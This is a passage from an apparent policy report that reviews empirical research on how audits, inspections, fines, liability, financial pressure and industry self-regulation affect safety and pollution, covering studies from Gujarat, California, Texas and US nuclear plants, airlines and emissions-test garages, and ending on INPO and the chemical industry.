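But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors win business. Plants that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a cursory review.

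The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in the regions around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
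3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same engineers to some of these plants too, without warning the auditors, and compared the engineers' readings with the auditors'.

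Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. Auditors had placed 73 percent of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, but the engineers found only 19 percent there. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. An auditor who wanted to avoid the expense of sampling could write down a passing number that would not attract attention.

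Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut these false reports by about 80 percent but didn't eliminate them. Under the new system, auditors still reported 39 percent of plants as just below the dust limit, while the engineers found 14 percent in that range.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system, so the improvement can't be explained by more honest firms choosing to join the reform. This comparison comes close to the ideal test of changing the incentives while keeping the same people, although an audit firm with several teams could have sent different staff to the two groups of plants.

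Plants in the reformed group also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one common measure of water pollution, 0.21 standard deviations was more than the entire legal limit, because many plants exceeded the limit several times over. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

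A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this result. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings shrinks the difference to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them because those plants had records of violations and other high readings.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the plants that cut their pollution were the dirtiest ones. The regulator's penalties help explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution above the limit but less than 1.5 times it, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than one case in ten, compared with more than seven in ten when pollution was above ten times the limit. An honest audit therefore greatly raised the expected penalty for the worst polluters, but not for plants slightly over the limit.

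The experiment can't show whether stopping companies from paying their own auditors would be enough, because the reformed plants got random assignment, central payment and re-checks as a package. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher pay and still invent the readings. Even if re-checks were in place, an auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency unless assignment was random.

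Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it started a year later. When it began, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after falling through the first year. This suggests that paying for accuracy had a separate effect, but other things could have changed between the two years.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They warn that the effects might fade after two years, for instance if the engineers who re-checked the readings started colluding with the auditors.

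### Why twice as many inspections changed little

In a second experiment with the regulator during the same period, the researchers doubled the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Compliance rose, as Becker's theory predicts, but only slightly.

*More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, published by Microeconomic Insights, reports that most plants had installed the pollution controls that the regulator required, and that the controls worked well when the plants used them. More inspections led some plants just above the pollution limit to move just below it, but few others changed their behaviour.

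The regulator penalised only the worst polluters. According to the researchers, an average plant would have escaped punishment even if inspectors had come every day. The regulator also already had a rough idea of which plants polluted most. Half of the plants got fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten. The experiment's extra inspections found many more plants above the pollution limit, but no more at five or ten times the limit.

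Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections cut pollution three times as much when the regulator chooses where to send them as when it sends the same number at random. This estimate comes from simulating a model of the regulator and the plants, so it is less certain than the experimental result. But it suggests that random inspections, though useful for research, can be a poor way to enforce a rule.

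The experiment also shows a practical problem with relying on rare but heavy penalties, which in Becker's simplest calculation can deter as well as frequent light ones. Closing a factory is so drastic that a regulator may save it for extreme cases. Microeconomic Insights compares this to impounding the car of one in every hundred speeding drivers, which lets most of the others keep speeding.

### Fines that firms could count on

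Three of the four researchers later worked with the same regulator on a system of more predictable penalties. In *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries*, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) studied 318 large coal-burning plants in and around Surat from 2019 to 2021. All the plants had to install devices that continuously measured their dust emissions.

The regulator randomly assigned 162 of these plants to a permit market. It capped their total dust emissions and required each plant to hold enough permits to cover its own share. Plants could buy and sell permits. Each period lasted four to six weeks, and any plant short of permits at the end faced a fine based on the size of its shortfall. The other 156 plants stayed under the old rules.

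Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 percent less dust than the other plants in the experiment. They also held enough permits 99 percent of the time, whereas compliance with the old limits had been 66 percent before the experiment. The two percentages measure compliance with different rules, so the lower emissions are better evidence that the market worked.

Better measurement alone can't explain the fall, since both groups had the monitoring devices. But the market allowed the regulator to punish plants based on the devices' readings, which it could not legally do under the old rules. In the first period, it fined a couple of plants that held too few permits to cover their emissions. Besides the new fines, the market let plants earn money by polluting less and selling their spare permits, and its cap turned out to be stricter than the old rules.

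The regulator also lowered the cap during the first several periods, after low permit prices showed that plants could comply cheaply. A company writing its own rules would have had less reason to make them stricter, because it would have had to pay for the extra precautions.

### Injuries and jobs in California

Inspections did more good in California. From 1996 to 2006, the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In the *Science* article behind Levine's testimony, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar uninspected firms.

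They counted injuries using claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees who get hurt at work. Firms also keep their own injury logs, but inspectors often find gaps in these logs and order firms to fill them. A firm can therefore appear more dangerous after an inspection just because it is recording more of its injuries.

Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of compensation claims by 26 percent. Levine says there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

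Critics of workplace regulation often say that it destroys jobs, so the researchers also looked for damage to the firms. They found no statistically significant effect on employment, payroll or sales, but their estimates were much more precise for some of these than for others:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
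| Payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

A large loss of jobs therefore looks unlikely, but the data can't rule out a substantial fall in sales. Inspected firms were also no more likely to go out of business. By 2006, 4.4 percent of them had disappeared, compared with 5.6 percent of the other firms.

The study is not quite a randomised experiment. According to a review by the US Department of Labor, the researchers didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn its random sample, so they had to build a comparison group from uninspected firms in the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion over which selected firms they visited. The department rates the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as "moderate" and notes that the two groups had similar trends before the inspections.

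Inspections seemed to work better in California than in Gujarat, though the comparison is loose because the studies measured different things. One possible reason is that inspectors in California taught firms something. Levine says that a firm may improve because it fixes a violation, because the inspector gives it useful information or because the visit makes people more aware of safety. Information may have been less useful to a factory owner in Gujarat who had pollution controls but left them switched off.

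Levine also estimates that a single inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. That range relies on executives' guesses about the indirect costs of injuries, such as lost production, and doesn't subtract what firms spent on becoming safer. But if the savings were close to that large, some firms had probably been neglecting precautions that would have paid for themselves, which is hard to reconcile with models in which firms always spot a profitable precaution. At some dangerous workplaces, pointing out hazards may help more than raising fines.

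### When a fine becomes a price

Penalties can also backfire. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied parents at ten private day care centres in Haifa, Israel, who collected their children late, forcing a teacher to stay after closing time. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of the paper, six centres introduced a fine and later removed it, while the other four served as a comparison.

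Gneezy and Rustichini first recorded for four weeks how many parents were late to collect their children from day care. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Over the next twelve weeks, more parents came late. When the centres dropped the fine, lateness did not fall back.

In the best-known explanation, described by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019), parents had felt that they ought to be on time until the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also argue that a penalty can change what people know. For example, a parent who had worried that the centre might expel her child could now conclude that the worst consequence was a charge of 10 shekels.

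The Haifa day-care result doesn't mean that fines make factories more dangerous. According to Living Economics, a teaching site, the day-care fine worked much like an ordinary price. It was the same however late a parent was, and it appeared on the monthly bill with the usual fees. A French city later tried fines that rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. It also told parents about the burden on staff and could exclude a child as a last resort. The result was the opposite of Haifa's.

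Industrial regulators can also set larger fines for larger violations and threaten to close a plant. In an industry where violations are already common, there is less goodwill for fines to destroy. When the first experiment in Gujarat ended, more than two in five pollution readings at plants under the old audit system were over the limit.

The day-care result is a more useful warning when people already follow a rule out of conscience and the proposed penalty is small. Suppose engineers refuse to skip a safety test because they think it would be wrong. If their company starts charging teams $500 for each skipped test, some engineers may decide that skipping one is acceptable as long as the team pays. Removing the charge might not restore their old attitude.

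### Rare disasters and powerful firms

Injuries and pollution violations happen often enough for researchers to count them, but catastrophes do not. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a major explosion each year, and better inspections would halve it. If researchers followed 409 inspected plants and 409 uninspected ones for five years, they would most likely see no explosions in either group. They would need more than 80,000 plants in each group to have a good chance of detecting the improvement.

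Randomised experiments would also be hard to run on frontier AI developers, because there are only about a dozen of them and they compete with one another. If a regulator imposed stricter audits on six chosen at random, the other six might speed up to get ahead of their audited rivals, or slow down because they faced less competition. Either way, their behaviour would no longer show what developers do when none of them faces the stricter audits.

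Disasters are rare, but researchers can simulate the risk in a laboratory game. They can pay volunteers to compete in a race where moving too fast may wipe out everyone's winnings, then vary the prize or the number of players to test whether people respond to rivals as the race models predict. But a volunteer who could lose $20 has much less at stake than an executive who could lose a company, and the volunteer has no shareholders, staff or regulators to answer to.

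The firms in these field studies also had little power over the rules. The plants in the audit experiment each had less than about $2 million in capital investment, and the Californian firms had an average of 34 employees. Gujarat's industry went to court to overturn the audit requirement but lost. A larger company might respond to a penalty by getting the rule weakened or, if the rule is the company's own, by rewriting it. A trial that records only violations would miss that change.

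## Statistical studies of liability, competition and financial pressure

Economists cannot randomly assign liability, debt or competition to firms, so they look for events that changed the incentives of some firms but not of similar ones, such as a new law or the sale of a power station. They then check whether safety changed more at the affected firms than at the others. These studies cover many more firms than the experiments did, in industries as dangerous as aviation and nuclear power. But without random assignment, a result is only as convincing as the researcher's case against other explanations.

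### Making oil producers pay for their wells

In theory, a firm with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause, known as a judgment-proof firm, has little reason to prevent the harm it cannot pay for. Thousands of oil producers in Texas were judgment-proof. An oil well that has stopped producing can contaminate groundwater unless its owner plugs it. Plugging costs money and earns nothing, so an owner with few assets may prefer to go out of business and leave the state with an "orphan" well. Around 2000, two in five Texas producers had revenue of less than about $86,000 a year.

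A Texas law passed in 2001 made this harder. Each producer had to obtain a bond when it next renewed its yearly licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The bond was a financial guarantee that would cover cleanup costs if the producer did not. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based the price on a producer's ability to pay for damage and its safety record. This therefore met, at least in part, Shavell's condition for insurance to improve incentives, which is that insurers can observe how careful their customers are.

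Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to follow what happened. Many small producers left the industry. The table shows the percentage of firms that left in each year, counting years from March to February:

| Size of producer | 2001 | 2002 (bonds required) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
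| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

According to Boomhower's online appendix, departing firms abandoned about 16 wells a month across the state before the change and about 3 a month afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23 percent for the average firm, with almost all of the improvement among small producers. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

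Other events in those years, such as a change in the oil price that drove out weak firms everywhere, might explain these results, so Boomhower compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, where producers faced no new requirement. Louisiana had no similar wave of departures. After he allowed for Louisiana's trend, the estimated fall in orphan wells was almost the same, but the estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51 percent. The blowout result is also the least certain, because he could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms to check that the newly bonded ones were responsible for the improvement.

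Part of the improvement came because the producers with the worst records tended to leave, and larger firms with better records took over much of their production. This complicates the debate over whether safety depends on incentives or character, because a penalty can improve safety by putting a careless owner out of business, even if it never makes him more careful. Small producers' output fell by about 5 percent, though Boomhower thinks some of the lost production may have done more harm than good.

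Even with the bonds, Texas has a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026), though the backlog might have been larger without them. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, a later study by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, tracked sales of American oil and gas wells and found that firms often sell wells that no longer earn much, especially to buyers with lower revenue. The sold wells produced about as much as similar wells, but their owners were less likely to plug them. A large company that could afford the cleanup can therefore avoid liability by selling the well to a small one that can't. Such sales may also save money for ordinary business reasons, as the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) notes, so not every sale is an attempt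 to avoid cleanup costs.

### Reactors that earn money only while they run

In the late 1990s, parts of the United States began opening their electricity markets to competition. Price-regulated utilities sold about half the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies that charged market prices for electricity. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

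In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared reactors that were sold with those that stayed with regulated utilities, before and after the sales. Safety improved on several measures at the reactors that were sold, and they also generated more electricity.

A company that sells power at the market price has a financial reason to keep its reactor safe. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day while it runs and nothing while it is shut, although the owner must still pay the staff and the lenders. A fault that closes it for ten days costs nearly $10 million in sales. A regulated utility could often recover some of its losses by charging customers more, so it had less reason to worry about a closure. Hausman likewise argues in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014) that managers who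 sell into a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents.

The size of the improvement is in doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined research that judges deregulation by counting unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting problems with the data and methods, they found that the sales had a much smaller and less significant effect. Their results also depended on whether they included 2008 and 2009. The sold reactors might also have improved anyway, for instance if their previous owners had been running them unusually badly. The evidence therefore supports Hausman's more cautious summary, that safety did not get worse and may have improved, better than a claim that the market made reactors much safer.

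The study also provides stronger evidence about common faults than about meltdowns. Faults that trip a reactor happen often enough for its owner to count the lost sales, and the owner bears that loss, whereas neighbours would bear most of the harm from a meltdown. Market prices give owners a reason to prevent breakdowns, but also a reason to put off a voluntary shutdown to inspect a suspicious pipe. The federal nuclear regulator and the industry's own peer-review body oversaw every reactor in both groups, so Hausman could not observe the effect of market incentives alone.

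### Airlines and factories short of money

The reactor sales changed how owners earned money, while other researchers have asked what happens when a company has less money. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin matters because crashes are expensive, so low profit in the same year could be a result of an accident rather than a cause.

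An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7 percent fewer accidents the next year. At early-1980s accident rates, this would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The basic estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

Rose tested whether the link between profits and safety might simply reflect good management, which could improve both even if money itself had no effect. She compared each airline with its own average over the years, which removes any lasting difference in management quality. The link became stronger and was estimated more precisely. Rose counts this as strong evidence against the management explanation, and it does rule out the simplest version. But if a poor chief executive arrived and damaged both profits and maintenance, the accidents would still appear to result from low profits.

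The link seemed to come from smaller airlines. Among the smallest in the study, the same increase in margin went with about a fifth fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents were too rare for Rose to be sure that the groups really differed, so she turned to incidents, which were almost 30 times as common. These are close calls and other hazards that airlines report to the federal aviation regulator. Among small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents. Among large airlines, the more profitable ones reported slightly more. Incident reports are weaker evidence than accidents, because a safety-conscious airline may report hazards that a careless one does not. Rose suggests that regulators may watch the largest airlines more closely, which would leave them less freedom to cut back on safety in a bad year.

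BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent difference between an airline's results and its profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. In both studies, very profitable airlines were fairly safe, but the findings differ for airlines that were doing terribly. One possible reason for Madsen's result is that a manager who is slightly short of a target can reach it by postponing some maintenance or training, while a manager who is far short has nothing to gain by trying.

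### Hitting the forecast

Company managers face such a target every quarter, when financial analysts publish forecasts of the company's earnings. Missing a forecast can lower the company's share price. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22 percent when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 were one cent per share below the forecast.

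Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies that met or barely beat their earnings forecasts with companies that missed or comfortably beat them. A company that only just meets its forecast is more likely to have strained to do so. The sample covered 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, with 35,350 yearly injury records from individual workplaces, according to an article of theirs reposted by Metroforensics (2017). Injury rates were 5 to 15 percent higher at the companies that met or barely beat their forecasts.

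Companies that narrowly met their earnings forecasts had more injuries than those that missed them, so a lack of money alone can't explain the injuries. Caskey and Ozel found two likelier causes. Employees at the companies that narrowly met their forecasts had heavier workloads, and managers had made unusual cuts to spending that is easy to postpone, which can include safety training. But an unexpected rush of orders could also explain the heavier workloads, since it could tire workers and lift earnings just over the forecast without any manager deciding to chase the target.

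Analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, and more discussion of safety when those companies' managers talk to analysts about earnings. This may be because analysts prefer to follow well-run companies. But if the effect is real, analysts' attention can make a company safer even though the targets they set can make it less safe.

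### Debt and injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied companies that had trouble finding money to invest. Such companies can easily cut safety spending because its benefits arrive slowly and are mostly accidents that don't happen. Using federal injury records from 2002 to 2009, they found that when a company's debt rose by a typical amount (one standard deviation), injuries at its workplaces the following year were 5.6 percent higher than average. Injuries that kept people off work for at least a day rose slightly more.

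They consider four other reasons why debt and injuries might go together:

- Heavy machinery is dangerous, and it is also good collateral for a loan.
- Bad managers may both injure people and run up debts.
- Fast-growing companies borrow a lot and employ many inexperienced workers.
- Injuries themselves cost money.

To get around these problems, Cohn and Wardlaw studied three events that increased or reduced some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the price of oil. Companies that gained money mostly became safer and companies that lost it mostly became more dangerous, especially if they were already deep in debt. A typical increase in cash flow would cut injuries by roughly 8 to 12 percent. The three events affected largely different companies, so while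 bad management could perhaps explain one of these results, it could explain all three only by coincidence.

An earlier study by Filer and Golbe (2003) found that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that its sample was small and that it compared different companies rather than the same workplace over time. The study also counted violations instead of injuries. A company short of money may keep the guard rails that inspectors look for but cut the training that they don't, and so have a good compliance record but more injured staff.

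When a company breaks a condition of a loan, the lender gains more say in how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety (2023)* finds that workplace safety got worse after such breaches, apparently because creditors pushed for lower costs.

Injuries seem to be bad for shareholders too. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was about 6 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in its injury rate. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some companies cut precautions that would have been worth paying for, because they needed the money sooner.

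### When the customer wants a lenient inspector

New York State requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested at private garages. The government sets the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere when *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied the market. With prices fixed, garages could still compete for customers by passing cars that should have failed.

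A driver whose car failed inspection was 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Losing a customer was expensive, because garages made far more from repairs than from tests. Servicing and repairing one popular model cost its owner over $2,200 a year. Like the factories in Gujarat that auditors depended on for work, drivers paid for their own inspections and usually did not want strict ones.

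Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. For each garage, they counted the rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. Each additional rival raised the share of cars that passed by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so each extra rival led garages to pass at least one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

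Bennett and colleagues did not observe cheating directly, and cars might pass more often in busy areas because the cars there are newer or because mechanics learn from one another. The researchers adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage. They also examined 442 test stations where competition should make no difference, because each served only the vehicles of an organisation such as a police department or a university and so had no customers to lose. Pass rates at these stations did not rise when other garages were near.

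Competition also mattered only where cheating was easy. A mechanic can clear a car's fault codes before a test, but this leaves some of the computer's self-checks incomplete. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two incomplete checks, while newer ones were allowed only one. Nearby rivals raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Better mechanics or a richer neighbourhood are unlikely to explain a break at exactly that model year.

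New garages responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. Without rivals nearby, they were a little stricter than established garages, so there is no sign that dishonest people were opening garages. Most newcomers closed within two years, and those surrounded by competitors had few ways to win customers other than leniency. Bennett and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Pierce and Snyder that inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rate of their new garage. This supports the structural explanation of conduct, though the garage's owner, who sets its habits, may still have a good deal of influence.

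In 2010, state officials carried out nearly 7,000 checks, some undercover, and revoked or suspended the licences of 175 garages. Evidently this enforcement did not cancel out the reward for leniency.

Carmakers may behave similarly. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions, using measurements from cars on the road. Buyers notice a car's price and power, but most of the harm from its exhaust falls on other people.

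### Bad publicity

Customers and workers can punish a careless company only if they know it is careless. In 2009, OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, began sending local newspapers and trade magazines press releases about workplaces where inspectors had found serious violations. It issued a release when the fines from an inspection reached $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the others. It did not announce these cutoffs publicly.

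*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff to make a comparison almost as good as random assignment. A factory with $41,000 in fines is probably much like one with $39,000, but only the first appears in the newspaper. Johnson looked at what happened afterwards at other workplaces nearby. In a 2017 draft of the study, a press release led to 73 percent fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres, a drop from an average of roughly 2.3 per inspection to 0.6. Serious accidents also became rarer.

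The published version estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The draft put the number at 40 or more, so the exact figure depends on the assumptions behind it. Even the lower estimate would be impressive for an agency that, together with its state counterparts, inspected fewer than 1 percent of American workplaces in 2016.

Managers who read about a neighbour's fine might have become more careful because they feared bad publicity, or because the article reminded them that OSHA exists. Johnson tried to distinguish these explanations by comparing places with strong and weak unions, since a reminder about inspectors should work in both. In the draft, workplaces improved only where unions were strong, whether or not their own staff belonged to one. Johnson concludes that managers feared workers would respond to the information,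 for example by demanding more pay or leaving. States with strong unions also differ in their industries and politics, so this comparison is less convincing than the one at the cutoff. If Johnson is right, publicising fines may be becoming less effective. An American Economic Association article about the research notes that unions have declined and local newspapers are struggling.

### When profit and competition help safety

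Competition and profit improve safety when a failure hurts the owner or the buyer, but reduce it when the buyer wants laxity or the failure hurts outsiders. This difference largely explains why competition corrupted New York's garages but apparently did no harm at the reactors. A driver whose dirty car passes its emissions test gets what he wanted while other people breathe the fumes, whereas a reactor breakdown immediately costs the owner money. Tsoy's model predicts the improvement in safety, since its travel agencies lose customers when a chatbot makes mistakes.

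Airlines fit this pattern less well than one might expect. Rose found more accidents at airlines that were short of money, even though passengers have a strong reason to want safe flights. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, and blames market failures. One is presumably that passengers can compare fares and legroom but not maintenance. Buyers must therefore be able to see a danger, as well as bear it, before they can push companies to reduce it. Johnson's press releases may have worked because they showed workers a danger they already faced.

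Making a company bear the cost of accidents is also not enough if it has no money to spend on preventing them. The indebted companies Cohn and Wardlaw studied seem to have cut precautions even though injuries reduced the companies' value. Requiring such a company to post a bond would do little except perhaps push it out of business, as happened to many small producers in Texas.

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), a study of American metal mines, is the hardest to reconcile with Rose's result. It uses swings in world metal prices, which no single mine controls. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and violations of safety rules both increased substantially, whereas Rose's result would suggest a decrease. But when a mine got more cash without its metal becoming more valuable, injuries fell.

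Profit therefore affects safety in two ways. It gives a company more money for precautions, but if the profit comes from a higher price, the company also loses more in sales for every hour it stops work to repair a machine or train its staff. In the mines, the second effect was generally stronger. Reactor owners also gained more from each hour of running after deregulation, but their safety did not suffer in the same way, probably because a fault at a reactor often shuts the whole plant, while a mine can usually keep digging after a worker breaks an arm. A high price gives owners a reason to prevent failures that stop production, but it mainly encourages them to keep working when the failures would not.

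## Case histories of industries that policed themselves

An accident at one company can hurt its competitors too. If a chemical plant explodes, the public may stop trusting every chemical company, and the government may write stricter rules for all of them. Companies in such an industry therefore have a reason to police one another.

Suppose an explosion at any of 50 chemical companies would cost its owner $200 million and each of the other 49 companies $10 million in lost sales and stricter regulation. The others would lose $490 million between them, but the owner counts only its own $200 million when it decides how much to spend on precautions. All 50 might gain from a rule that made everyone more careful. Each would gain even more if the other 49 followed the rule but it secretly skipped the precautions to save money.

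Economists call this free riding. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, add that careless companies may be especially keen to join an industry scheme, because membership makes them look like everybody else. Whether a scheme overcomes these problems should depend on who can punish a member, who sees the inspection results, whether insurers or the state back the scheme, and how badly one member's failure hurts the rest. The nuclear, chemical and AI industries have arranged these things very differently.

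### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The utilities that owned America's nuclear plants responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants and sets standards for running them. Joining is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, as Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

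Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, wrote the first in-depth history of the change that followed and judged it a surprising success. His title describes the utilities' position, since a bad accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, warns that a serious event at any plant, including a newcomer's, would cause trouble for the whole industry. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, for example, halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and spurred Germany to abandon nuclear power, according to Camacho.

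INPO describes its methods in its own part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). A full peer review typically brings 18 to 25 experts to a plant, and a smaller INPO team visits about two years later. The inspectors watch operators handle simulated emergencies and give the plant an overall score from 1 to 5. They present the results to the utility's chief executive in person and often add hunches about problems that have not yet affected performance.

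According to Rees, INPO also held meetings where it showed chief executives the latest grades of every utility by name, so an executive with a bad plant had to sit among peers who knew about it. This put pressure on the person who controlled the plant's budget, who might otherwise never have heard about problems such as a neglected pump.

INPO can't fine a utility or close a plant. If a utility ignores its standards, INPO's chief executive may confront the utility's chief executive, INPO may go to the utility's board, or the utility may have to explain itself to INPO's board. But the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can close a plant, and King and Lenox borrow Rees's phrase to call it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

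Insurers add to the pressure. Camacho reports that they refer to INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. The federal Price-Anderson Act also requires reactor operators to share the cost of any accident too large for the plant's own insurance, so they partly insure one another. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO and has little respect for the federal regulator, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Even if he exaggerates, INPO helps insurers judge how careful a plant is, which was Shavell's condition for insurance to improve safety.

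It is hard to say how much safer INPO has made nuclear power. INPO reports that unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer and that far fewer plants get poor scores, but it awards those scores itself. Camacho also cites a finding from a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology model that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. However, the federal regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the utilities had their own financial reasons to avoid shutdowns. Since every utility joined INPO, researchers have no similar American plants outside it for comparison.

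Secrecy makes INPO harder to judge. It keeps its data on a members-only website and gives the federal regulator just a subset. Staff may admit mistakes more readily if the public won't hear about them, but people who live near a plant can't check whether the inspectors were too lenient. INPO also gets its authority from the chief executives whose plants it grades. And it has sometimes acted only after problems appeared. In 2003, it started a new programme of visits after leaks of borated water had corroded parts of the barrier that holds in reactors' coolant, so its earlier inspections had evidently not been enough.

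The federal regulator, the NRC, still trusts INPO a great deal. Its chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has defended a plan for fewer federal inspections by arguing that the industry's safety culture is very strong. This argument is risky if utilities listen to INPO partly because they fear the regulator.

INPO also has to win over new companies that want to build reactors, many of them founded by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join soon, while Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. Some hesitation is reasonable, because INPO built its methods around large conventional reactors and many of the newcomers have no reactors running yet. But a company that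 operated reactors and stayed out would be a free rider, benefiting from a reputation that others work to protect and that one accident at its plant could ruin.

### Chemicals after Bhopal

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 percent in 1980. Industry polls found that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that such codes have appeared only in industries that the public and the government distrust.

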